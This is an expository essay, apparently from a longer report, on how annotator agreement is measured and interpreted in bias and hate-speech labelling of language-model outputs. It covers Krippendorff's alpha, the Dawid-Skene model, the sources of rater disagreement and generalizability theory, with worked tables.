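How much raters agree depends heavily on what researchers ask them to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive instructions, which invite raters to give their own view, from prescriptive instructions, which tell them to apply one written standard. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive instructions, while a social media company that wants a filter to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that many dataset creators choose neither and end up with labels that represent neither a range of opinions nor a consistent rule.

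They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts. They assigned 60 raters at random to three groups of 20 and asked everyone to label every post as hateful or not. The last column below is approximate, derived from the published agreement and kappa.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | How often a second rater confirms the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 | 36% |
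| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 82% |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 32% |

The control group's results show that the detailed guidelines raised agreement. Its raters answered the same question as the prescriptive group and had a definition, but they agreed no more than the raters who gave their personal opinions. In both of these groups, raters also tended to disagree about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views, even when asked to apply criteria.

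The published figures also imply that raters in each group used the rarer label for 17 to 20 percent of the posts. If it was the same label in all three groups, the instructions had little effect on the overall share of posts labelled hateful, although they greatly affected agreement about individual posts. Two studies of social bias could likewise report similar bias rates even if their raters disagreed about which outputs were biased.

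Since the groups were random, the raters with detailed guidelines probably had personal opinions as varied as everyone else's. Their kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 people could apply the same guidelines and get much the same result. This is replicability in Krippendorff's sense. It is good evidence that a post breaks a particular rule, but not that most people find the post hateful or that the rule defines hate correctly. Ahuvia makes the same point about content analysis in general. Trained raters follow rules instead of their own intuitions, so their agreement "in no way indicates that the codings reflect a popular or widespread interpretation".

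An agreement score therefore means something different under each kind of instruction. With prescriptive instructions, Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement much as content analysts do, as a sign that the raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. They argue that with descriptive instructions, the score can at best indicate how subjective the task is.

The DyMT-ESB codebook was prescriptive, so on this account the low kappa would be a reason to revise the codebook, for example by adding a rule about when an explanation of stigma makes a stereotype more credible.

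More rules may not be enough, however. Röttger and colleagues point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines. Ahuvia thinks rules can't cover every case even in principle, because the meaning of a phrase depends on its context and nobody can write a rule for every possible context.

Someone also has to choose the standard. Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. But anyone can read written guidelines and object to them. A majority vote among raters who gave their own opinions also imposes a standard, but outsiders have no text to examine.

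Matching labels can also hide different reasons. Two raters might both mark the reply about the crowded hostel as biased, one because it likens migrants to vermin and the other because it blames them for the crowding. Alpha counts this as full agreement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that raters seldom record which guideline led them to a label, and proposes that they report the relevant guidelines along with the label. It identifies only one earlier method that required this, from a project on antisemitism.

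### The qualitative objection to agreement tests

Some qualitative researchers reject agreement tests altogether. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding language data, explains that they regard the researcher as the measuring instrument, made sensitive by long immersion in the setting where people spoke or wrote. Outsiders without that experience have no reason to interpret the text the same way, so their disagreement doesn't count against the researcher's reading. Similarly, a disabled reader who has often heard "inspirational" used as a put-down may recognise an insult that a panel without that experience would miss.

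Other qualitative researchers compare their labels to learn from the differences. The chapter quotes the sociologist Kathy Charmaz, who writes that people's perspectives, social locations and experiences affect how they code. She argues that a team can examine these differences for new insights instead of dismissing the colleague who differs.

Ahuvia would replace agreement tests for complex judgements with what he calls public justifiability. Researchers submit the texts, or a random sample of them, with their labels and reasons, and reviewers decide whether the labels are defensible. He also recommends that raters work together, since a group notices more than any one member, whereas Krippendorff requires them to work independently. Ahuvia points out that scientists already justify their interpretations of results by giving reasons for other experts to assess, without asking three graduate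 students to reach the same explanation of an experiment independently.

Krippendorff sympathises with part of this criticism, especially the complaint that content analysts chop texts into rigid units to suit their statistics. But he thinks researchers should still try to measure reliability when it is difficult. Qualitative researchers also assign passages to categories, he argues, and should not assume that other readers would find those categories self-evident. They already accept some interpretations as valid and reject others as groundless, and an agreement test makes these judgements explicit.

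Krippendorff's reply is convincing when researchers want to count biased replies. Suppose one team rates model A's replies, another rates model B's, and the second team finds twice as many biased replies. Unless the teams have also rated some of the same replies, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the models or the teams. Publishing each team's reasons would not settle this, because Ahuvia asks reviewers to accept a well-supported interpretation even when it differs from their own, so both teams could pass review with incompatible labels.

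The reply is weaker against Charmaz. A researcher can measure agreement without discarding the disagreements, by finding the outputs on which raters disagree and then asking the raters for their reasons.

*Achieving Reliability* recommends agreement tests as a way to show that definitions are clear and procedures explicit, but does not expect every judgement to pass. The more a judgement depends on knowing the original setting, the less agreement a researcher should expect from outsiders. Almost anyone can tell whether a speaker has mentioned an author by name, but perhaps only the speaker can tell whether a statement was a deliberate lie.

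Content analysis also has a method, which Ahuvia calls reception-based content analysis, for measuring how different audiences understand a text. If the A and B raters in Table 1 represented two audiences, a researcher using this method would report a separate bias rate for each. Each rate would be reliable if new raters from the same audience produced a similar one.

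## The assumption that each item has one correct category

Critics often associate agreement coefficients with the belief that every text has one right label. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026), for example, describes an "agreement paradigm" in which disagreement is noise around a single hidden truth, and names Krippendorff's alpha among its measures of quality. That can't be quite right about Krippendorff, who denies that texts have meanings independent of their readers. But the belief is common in practice. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, calls it the traditional basis of labelled datasets. The argument behind the usual practice has four steps:

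1. Each item has one right category under the codebook.
2. Raters are interchangeable, so it should not matter which qualified rater judged an item.
3. Disagreement between raters is therefore error.
4. Researchers should therefore repair or discard data with a low alpha.

The assumption that each output has one correct category is enough to imply that disagreement involves error. If two raters then put an output in different categories, at least one of them is wrong, whether or not the raters are interchangeable.

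If raters are not interchangeable, so that labels change when one qualified rater replaces another, other researchers cannot reproduce the data. This can be a reason to repair or discard the data even if nobody made a mistake. A content analyst can therefore do either without believing that each item has one correct category.

### When a codebook settles the category

Some codebooks give every item one correct category. If the rule is to mark each reply that contains the word "vermin", a rater who overlooks the word has made an error. Craggs and Wood (2005), in *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, give labelling words by their grammatical role as an example, and suggest that training may reduce raters' personal leanings in such tasks. They call a phenomenon subjective when there is no obvious way to map each item onto a category.

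The DyMT-ESB codebook did not settle the category of the reply about people with unconventional looks. A new rule for such replies would make one label correct from then on, but it wouldn't show that the raters who chose the other label had misapplied the old codebook.

Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, give two reasons to doubt the single "ground truth" that researchers use to score language software. Often more than one answer is correct, and even when only one is, raters disagree so much that it is hard to identify. Only the first reason contradicts the assumption that each item has one correct category. The second makes that category hard to find, which more raters or better statistics might solve.

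*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images. Alpha was 0.76, and no expert matched the majority on more than 89 percent of the images. Much of this disagreement was probably error, since most of the patients presumably either had the condition or did not. But the question of whether a reply normalises a stereotype may not have one correct answer, so the same alpha would not show that the raters had made errors.

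### What the formula requires

The ordinary version of alpha requires each rater to assign one category to each item. This requirement restricts the form of the data and is much weaker than the claim that each item has one correct category.

The formula for alpha contains no assumption about correctness. If each output had a correct category, reversing all 60 ratings in Table 1, so that "biased" became "not biased" and vice versa, would switch which ratings were correct. Alpha would still be 0.51, because the same pairs would match and the two category totals would swap.

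Alpha requires interchangeable raters, but researchers impose that condition, and the raters may not meet it. In Table 1, replacing one A rater with another changes no labels, but replacing an A rater with a B rater changes four out of ten. Craggs and Wood recommend using more raters when individuals lean towards different labels, so that no one person has much influence. But more raters would not remove the split in Table 1. If the researcher kept adding A and B raters in equal numbers, alpha would level off at about 0.58.

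### Where disagreement becomes error

Researchers assume that each item has one correct category when they interpret disagreement as error or merge raters' labels into one. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) urged computational linguists to adopt kappa from content analysis because the statistics they were using to defend subjective judgements were hard to interpret or compare. They could use kappa without assuming that each item had a correct label, but they made that assumption when they gave each item a single "gold" label, at least if they then scored software as right or wrong against it.

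According to Cabitza and colleagues, researchers remove disagreement by training raters to apply the criteria more uniformly, asking them to discuss difficult cases, or settling the label by vote. Voting is the fastest and cheapest method. Cabitza and colleagues trace these methods to the belief, criticised by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty in 2015, that every example has only one correct interpretation.

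When each item has one correct category, majority voting works well. If each rater is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three raters will be right in about 90 percent of cases, and a majority of five in about 94 percent, because most of the raters are unlikely to be wrong about the same item. When an item has no correct category, the vote can only identify the most common opinion in the panel. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, argues that majority voting therefore silences minority perspectives in tasks such as judging toxicity.

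Researchers still use datasets with low agreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion, and 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Both values are far below the threshold under which content analysts would repair or discard the data. Researchers who merge such labels by vote rely more heavily than content analysts do on the assumption that each item has one correct category, since they expect the vote to recover that category from data that fall short of the threshold.

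### A model with one hidden truth

Dawid and Skene (1979) built the assumption into a statistical model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were concerned with errors in patients' records and wanted to estimate how often each observer went wrong when nobody knew the patient's "true" response. Researchers now use the method to merge many kinds of labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), for instance, used it to decide how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated the people in a set of video clips were.

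The model has three sets of unknowns, which the manual for Stan, a statistical programming language, sets out:

- the true category of each item;
- the prevalence of each category, meaning its share of all items;
- each rater's response pattern, meaning how often the rater gives each label to items that truly belong to each category.

It also assumes that raters respond independently once the true category is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls its key assumption. The probability that an item belongs to a category is then proportional to

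prevalence of the category × the probability of each rater's label if that category is true,

with one such probability for every rater who judged the item.

Estimating the true categories requires the raters' error rates, and estimating the error rates requires the true categories, so the algorithm alternates between them. It first guesses the categories, usually from the votes, and calculates each rater's error rates as if the guess were right. It then recalculates the categories, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, and repeats both calculations until the estimates stop changing much.

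Table 1 shows what this does to a split between groups. On items 7 to 10 the votes are tied, so the starting probability that each is biased is 50 percent. The four items together count as two biased outputs, which with items 5 and 6 makes four out of ten, a prevalence of 0.4. On this guess the A raters catch every biased output but wrongly flag a third of the unbiased ones, while the B raters flag nothing wrongly but miss half of the biased ones. For item 7, the two possibilities then have these weights:

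biased: 0.4 × 1³ × 0.5³ = 0.050

not biased: 0.6 × (1/3)³ × 1³ = 0.022

The probability that item 7 is biased rises to 0.050/0.072, or 69 percent. The next rounds continue in the same direction.

| Round | Probability that items 7–10 are biased | Share of unbiased outputs each A rater flags | Share of biased outputs each B rater misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 24% | 58% |
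| 2 | 93% | 6% | 65% |
| 3 | 99.9% | under 1% | 67% |

After three rounds, a tied vote has become near certainty, with no new information about the outputs or the raters' competence. The A raters now appear to make no errors, and the B raters appear to miss two thirds of all biased outputs. The tie broke towards A because the ratings are more probable under the model if three people missed many biased outputs than if three people wrongly flagged many unbiased ones.

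Changing the panel can reverse this result. If one A rater leaves, the three B raters outvote the two remaining A raters on items 7 to 10. Starting from the majority labels, the algorithm converges on "not biased" for all four items. The estimated bias rate falls from 60 to 20 percent, and the A raters now appear to be the ones making mistakes.

The ratings suggest that the model is unsuitable. Of the six supposedly biased outputs, all three B raters missed exactly items 7 to 10. If a rater missed each of the six independently with probability two thirds, the chance of missing exactly those four would be about 2 percent.

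Dawid and Skene's popular method works well when each item has a true label. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters of varying accuracy who sorted products, and the method recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when raters may have different systematic leanings. It also describes GLAD, an extension that lets items differ in difficulty. GLAD can treat a disputed output as a difficult item, but the output still has only one correct label.

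In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) applied the model to DICES, two sets of chatbot conversations that large panels rated safe or unsafe. In the set where nearly every rater had rated nearly every conversation, the model assigned 98 percent of the conversations to one category with more than 99 percent confidence. Across the two sets, it estimated that raters recognised unsafe conversations 78 to 83 percent of the time but safe ones only 50 to 61 percent, close to chance. Kohli concludes that the model treats legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

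That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, as Kohli partly acknowledges. The test compared the model's output with the raw vote shares, so it shows that the model removes disagreement, as its designers intended. If each conversation really was either safe or unsafe, the model may have worked correctly.

A simulation can avoid this difficulty because the researcher decides what each rater believes. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, and gave the groups opposite opinions on some of 500 items. Some raters also labelled at random part of the time. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three related methods recovered the majority's opinions accurately, but all five got more of the minority's opinions wrong as the groups differed on more items.

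Some of that loss is unavoidable, since no single label can match two opposite opinions. Less obviously, estimates of raters' competence also suffer. Estimates from MACE, the closest of the related methods, correlated at 0.58 with raters' true competence, compared with 0.81 for a new model that allows each group its own answer. Ivey and colleagues warn that a researcher using the older models could mistake careful raters who disagree systematically for poor ones.

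Their model still assumes that each item has a correct category, but lets that category differ between groups. It also needs enough raters from each group. When the minority made up 30 percent of the raters, five ratings per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92 percent accuracy. When the minority made up 10 percent, even 15 ratings per item did not reach that accuracy.

### Three patterns with the same alpha

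Dawid and Skene's model estimates error rates for each rater, although it can assign a high error rate to someone who only holds a different opinion. Alpha ignores which rater gave each rating, so very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same score. Table 2 keeps the first six items of Table 1 but changes who objects to the last four, so that only group A calls items 7 and 8 biased and only group B calls items 9 and 10 biased.

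| Items | Each of the three A raters | Each of the three B raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | not biased | not biased |
| 5–6 | biased | biased |
| 7–8 | biased | not biased |
| 9–10 | not biased | biased |

*Table 2. Each group objects to two outputs that the other accepts.*

In Table 3 the last four items again split three to three, but now the groups are divided internally.

| Items | The three A raters | The three B raters |
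|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | all not biased | all not biased |
| 5–6 | all biased | all biased |
| 7 and 9 | two biased, one not biased | one biased, two not biased |
| 8 and 10 | one biased, two not biased | two biased, one not biased |

*Table 3. Both groups are divided on the last four outputs.*

In all three tables, raters split three to three on four items, and the totals of "biased" and "not biased" ratings are the same. The coincidence tables are therefore identical, so all three tables have the same observed disagreement, the same expected disagreement, and an alpha of 0.51.

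Calculating alpha separately for each group reveals a difference. In Tables 1 and 2, raters from the same group never disagree, so alpha within each group is 1. In Table 3, each trio has three pairs per item, and two of the three do not match on each of the four divided items. For either group this gives

Dₒ = (4 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.267

Dₑ = (2 × 12 × 18) / (30 × 29) = 0.497

and an alpha of 1 − 0.267/0.497, or 0.46.

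| | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, all six raters | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Alpha within group A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Alpha within group B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Share of A's ratings that are "biased" | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of B's ratings that are "biased" | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The three cases call for different responses, but a researcher who sees only 0.51 might rewrite the codebook in all of them. The ratings in Table 1 would fit two groups with different thresholds, because A flags everything that B flags and four more outputs. In Table 2 neither group is stricter overall, and each objects to something that the other accepts. Perhaps items 7 and 8 contain a slur that only A recognises, and items 9 and 10 one that only B recognises. In Table 3, a rater's group does little to predict how that rater will judge an output that divides raters.

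The within-group alphas do not distinguish Table 1 from Table 2. To do that, a researcher has to compare the groups' labels, either item by item or with a coefficient designed for comparing groups. A researcher also cannot tell from the within-group or overall alphas which group is right, if either is.

### The defence of alpha

Krippendorff and his colleagues could reasonably reply that alpha correctly measures what it was designed to measure. In each of the three tables, two randomly chosen raters out of the six who labeled a random output will disagree 24 percent of the time. Someone who wants to know whether a different rater would have given the same label therefore has equal reason to worry in each case. Hayes and Krippendorff accordingly call systematic disagreements "evidence of unreliability", which they can be even if no rater was wrong.

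Researchers can also calculate alpha within a group of raters, because the formula works for any set of two or more. Krippendorff wrote in 2004 that alpha had grown into a family of coefficients, which can measure the reliability of individual coders and of subsets of the items. Calculating it for subsets of raters extends the same idea. A researcher can therefore find the pattern in Table 1 with the existing tools of reliability theory.

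This defence holds for the coefficient but not for the usual way of reporting it. A researcher has to record each rater's group and then decide to calculate alpha by group. Readers of the study cannot calculate the group alphas from an overall alpha, or even from the full coincidence table.

### When disagreement has a pattern

For some uses, the difference between the tables matters more than the value of alpha. Suppose items 7 to 10 all concern migrants and the other six do not, and a researcher asks whether the model treats migrants worse. In Table 1, both groups of raters call the same third of the other replies biased, but the A raters call all four replies about migrants biased and the B raters call none of them biased, so the two groups give opposite answers. In Table 3, both groups call 50 percent of the replies about migrants biased and 33 percent of the rest. Disagreement makes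 that estimate less certain, but it doesn't reverse the result.

A similar problem arises when software is trained on ratings. Craggs and Wood argued that researchers should be unwilling to train a system on imperfect data because the system would replicate the raters' inconsistency. The simulation by Reidsma and Carletta suggests that this is too strict for random errors. Their network learned to ignore such errors and did better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones.

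When the simulated rater overused one label, the risk of misleadingly high test scores depended on how strongly the real labels were related to the features the network learned from. If the relationship was very strong, scores were misleadingly high only when kappa was below about 0.55, but if it was moderate or strong, they were misleadingly high even at kappa values that researchers commonly tolerate.

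Every item in the simulation had a true label, so harm could be measured as distance from the truth. Items rated for social bias may have no true label, but a related harm is still possible. An automated judge trained mostly on A raters' labels would learn their reading of items 7 to 10 and would score well when tested on more of their labels. A company that relied on that score could mistake one group's standard for everyone's.

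Reidsma and Carletta therefore advise researchers to spend less effort on the exact amount of disagreement and more on its form. They mention comparing how often each rater uses each label. This would expose the split in Table 1, where A raters say "biased" three times as often as B raters, but not the one in Table 2, where every rater says it four times. They also propose taking only the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's. That test is useless with two categories, because the labels on those items are always opposite. Calculating agreement for each pair of raters does expose the split in Table 2, because two raters from the same group match on all ten outputs, while two from different groups match on only six.

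## Kinds of disagreement and how to tell them apart

Two raters can disagree about whether an output is biased for at least five reasons:

- A slip is a mistake by the rater's own standard. A model writes "it isn't true that old people can't learn to use a tablet", and a rater who skims past "isn't true" marks the reply as biased.
- Some texts support several readings. Asked for a joke about national character, a model piles up so many clichés about the Dutch that it may be mocking the clichés or merely repeating them.
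- Raters have personal thresholds, meaning that some need to see more of a quality than others before they apply the label. Two raters find "get her something simple" slightly patronising to an elderly neighbour, but only one thinks that slightly is enough.
- A personal reading is one person's stable interpretation of a particular text. A rater whose old boss used "bubbly" to mean "not serious" marks a job reference containing the word as sexist.
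- Group-linked disagreement follows the social groups to which raters belong. Disabled raters object when a model calls a wheelchair user "inspirational" for going to work, and other raters see a compliment.

These kinds differ in when the disagreement comes back.

| Kind | The same raters label the output again | New raters from the same groups label it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | It usually disappears | It usually disappears |
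| Several readings | The panel splits again, but some raters may switch sides | They split again |
| Personal threshold | The same people are strict, here and on similar outputs | It depends on how strict the new raters are |
| Personal reading | The same person objects to the same output | It usually disappears |
| Group-linked | The groups still differ | The groups differ again |

The kinds can overlap. A group of raters may share a threshold, as in Table 1, or a reading, as in Table 2. An unclear codebook can increase every kind of disagreement except slips, because raters who lack a rule fall back on their own judgement. Missing context can do the same. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where raters cannot tell whether it is hate speech without knowing who wrote it.

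Other classifications are coarser. Xu and Jurgens describe one with four causes: sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Its creators found that subjectivity caused most disagreement about offensive language, but that category would include thresholds, personal readings and group differences. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort disagreement by task instead. They treat disagreement about manifest content as noise and disagreement about projective content as signal, but warn that every task contains some noise. A researcher who knows a task's type therefore knows what to expect, but not why raters disagreed about a particular output.

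### Disagreement that comes from the text

Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), writing as content analysts, argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that some texts are open enough in meaning to fit more than one category, so careful raters with a good codebook will still disagree about them. They call this valid disagreement because it accurately records a property of the text, whereas content analysts usually attribute disagreement to individual raters' biases or random mistakes. They trace valid disagreement to three sources.

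Ambiguity comes from too little information. During the 2020 US election campaign, the columnist Thomas Friedman tweeted "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?", and raters had to decide what he was predicting. Raters face the same difficulty when a model answers a question about a neighbourhood with "well, you know what people there are like".

Polysemy comes from too much information, when a text has several meanings at once. Baden and colleagues give the example of ethnic humour that exaggerates stereotypes to criticise them. Raters who must choose one category for such a text will pick different parts of its meaning. Multi-valued alpha lets them record more than one category, but Baden and colleagues point out that a list of categories still misses any meaning that arises from the clash between them.

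Categories are interchangeable when the text is clear but the codebook offers two ways to record it. The politician Stacey Abrams tweeted that Trump "will likely not win", which raters could code as a likely defeat or an unlikely victory. Similarly, if a bias codebook has raters record which group a reply favours or demeans, one rater could code "men make better engineers than women" as praise of men and another as contempt for women.

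More rules can usually force agreement, but Baden and colleagues think this often sacrifices too much. If raters record only explicit statements, they miss most of what people hint at. In a study of conspiracy theories in news comments, only a tiny fraction of posts were unambiguous. If the codebook instead requires raters to read as a suspicious person would, the study measures how one imagined reader would react. Disagreement over interchangeable categories is easier to fix, since raters agree about the meaning and a researcher can merge equivalent codes before calculating alpha.

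Baden and colleagues also say that every available measure of reliability assumes one correct category. That is true of the usual interpretation of alpha but not of its formula.

Their main practical claim is that valid disagreement recurs on the same texts "regardless of the identity of coders", whereas an individual's bias appears across the texts that person labels. They therefore propose having many raters label each text, estimating how much of the disagreement the texts themselves predict, and discounting that part when judging reliability.

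Recurrence alone does not show that a disagreement is valid. A third of readers may misread a double negative every time. A vague codebook also produces recurring splits, so a study that excused them all would excuse errors caused by its own instructions. It is therefore essential to take the further step that Baden and colleagues recommend and read the divisive cases to judge whether each label is defensible.

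Their argument also doesn't cover group-linked disagreement, which depends on which groups the raters come from. Suppose 100 new raters judge item 7. If each group is evenly split on the item, about 50 raters will call it biased, whatever the mix of groups. But in Table 1 the A raters call item 7 biased and the B raters do not, so the new panel will split evenly only if it is half A and half B, and a panel of 100 A raters would all agree.

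Baden and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that readings shaped by an audience's beliefs and circumstances lack the intersubjective quality that content analysis needs, and they leave those readings to reception studies. But they also recommend "diverse populations of coders", such as different identity groups, to reveal how cultural context affects the ratings. If raters disagree in the same way within each group, that supports the claim that the disagreement comes from the text. Otherwise, the pattern depends on the raters' identity and is a subject for reception studies.

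The two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, the economist Paul Krugman predicted that it would be almost impossible for Trump to win re-election "legitimately". Baden and colleagues count at least five valid ways to code this prediction, and say that ideology affects which reading people prefer. People of any political group can see that "legitimately" is vague, but different groups may interpret it differently.

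For bias ratings, their argument applies to the joke about the Dutch and to the DyMT-ESB reply about people with unconventional looks, which fits both of the codebook's categories. Raters who disagree about these may all be right. The argument doesn't apply to the "inspirational" reply if each group finds its meaning perfectly clear. Deciding whether the disabled raters' objection is evidence about the output requires a separate argument.

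### Asking the same rater twice

The simplest way to look for slips is to have the same raters label the same outputs again, but researchers rarely do this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves.

They then ran their own test on four tasks, each with 50 items chosen because the original raters had disagreed about them. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled every item twice, two weeks apart.

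| Task | Two different raters agree | One rater gives the same label twice |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |

In an earlier experiment, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found almost the same consistency for hate speech, 74.5 percent (*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*).

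On offensive language, raters disagreed with each other about 32 percent of the time and with their own earlier labels about 26 percent of the time. If each rater has a settled label for every text and departs from it at random, these figures imply that raters depart from it about 15 percent of the time and that two raters' settled labels differ on only about one text in eight. Most of the disagreement on these texts could therefore come from raters' own inconsistency rather than from differences in perspective.

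But a rater can give inconsistent labels without making a careless mistake. Someone who sees both sides of the joke about the Dutch may choose one label this month and the other next month. Conversely, a rater who has misunderstood the codebook may make the same error every time, and one who remembers their first label may repeat it without thinking.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement together to identify why raters disagree. If raters disagree with one another but are each consistent, they probably differ in perspective. If they are also inconsistent, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters did poor work. To check this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two agreed poorly on the classification, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, and the final classification did not predict either kind of agreement.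 Abercrombie and colleagues conclude that the test failed to separate subjectivity from ambiguity, although it had only 16 raters.

Repeat ratings also cannot separate a personal reading from a group-linked one, because both are stable.

### Asking for reasons and a second look

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters each judged 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one label per pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. This produced 1,933 labels with reasons, and the raters later reviewed their labels.

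At least a month later, the same four raters saw all the labels and reasons for each item, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label on an item as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason for it. One item pairs the statement that Jesuits made little effort to convert local people with a second statement that the Jesuits' presence helped to convert them. One rater had labeled the second statement as both following from the first and contradicting it. On review, all four raters, including that one, rejected the claim that it follows.

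| Labels kept | Number | Different labels per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those their own author still accepted | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two of the other three raters accepted | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By this definition, 188 of the 500 items contained at least one error. Many items still had more than one label after the raters had rejected their own errors. This matters for bias ratings because some apparent differences of opinion are errors, but removing them does not leave one label per item.

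The rise in alpha is weaker evidence, especially in the last row. Deleting labels that most other raters reject tends to increase agreement whether the labels were wrong or merely unpopular.

VariErr's design is still fairer than the second phase of DyMT-ESB, in which raters reviewed only the items where they differed from the automated judge and saw only the judge's reasons. VariErr's raters reviewed every item and could accept several labels. If a rater accepts both labels on review, the original disagreement may have come from the rating form. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models this possibility statistically, separating the options a rater would consistently endorse from errors and from the effect of having to choose one.

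When raters reject their own label on a second look, we can't tell why. They may have noticed a slip, been persuaded by a colleague's reason, or decided that the label was fine but the explanation poor. In one item, raters read that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, then judged what follows about the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction and later rejected that answer, so the label counts as an error, even though two of the other three raters found the reason sound.

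Someone who still accepts their first label may have a strict threshold, a personal reading of the text, or a reading shared by their social group. Written reasons help to distinguish a threshold ("patronising, but only mildly") from a reading ("this treats going to work as heroic"). Researchers also need information about the raters to connect these reasons with social groups. In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend inviting raters to share relevant experiences, values and beliefs as well as the reasons for their labels. All this takes time. The VariErr raters each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second.

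### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in a set of scores. It separates sources of error that classical test theory combines (Brennan, 1992, *Generalizability Theory*). Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, proposed using it for labelled texts.

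For raters from several groups who all judge the same outputs, a suitable model is

rating = overall average + item + group + rater + item-by-group + residual.

Each term after the average is a departure from what the earlier terms predict. If the departures are independent, their variances add up:

σ²(total) = σ²(item) + σ²(group) + σ²(rater) + σ²(item × group) + σ²(residual).

The next table divides the variation in Tables 1 to 3, with "biased" scored as 1 and "not biased" as 0. All three tables have an alpha of 0.51. The last column is for a version of Table 1 in which two of the three raters who call items 7 to 10 biased are from group A and one is from group B, which leaves alpha at 0.51.

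| Source | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 | Three strict raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Group | 17% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Rater within group | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Item by group | 25% | 42% | 5% | 3% |
| Residual | 0% | 0% | 37% | 22% |

*Shares of the squared differences from the overall average. The figures for Table 3 assume that all six raters say "biased" equally often. A full analysis would use many more raters to estimate the variances in the populations they come from.*

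The item term is large when some outputs get more "biased" votes than others, which is the variation a bias study is meant to measure. Bayerl and Paul interpret a large item term as a sign that some material is harder to label, but the scores in their example were percentages of agreement rather than ratings.

The group term measures how much more often one group says "biased" overall, and the rater term measures how much stricter some people are than others in their own group. The item-by-group term measures how much the difference between groups changes from output to output. It is largest in Table 2, where each group objects to two outputs that the other accepts. The residual is the remaining variation, which is largest in Table 3 because group membership explains little there.

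The reliability model has no separate term for a text that supports several readings. Raters' votes on such a text average out near the middle, and their disagreement is counted in the residual. To test for valid disagreement, a researcher has to compare how evenly raters split on each output and check whether new raters split on the same outputs. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a step of this kind, in which two new people label the texts from the same instructions and their departures from the reference labels are used to estimate the task's ambiguity. New raters can also make mistakes, so Xu and colleagues use people with relevant expertise, give them a small sample and set no time limit.

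The residual also contains slips and personal readings. Nobody can separate them when each rater scores each output only once, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) acknowledges for its essay scores. Repeat ratings would divide the residual into a part that each rater reproduces and a part that changes between occasions.

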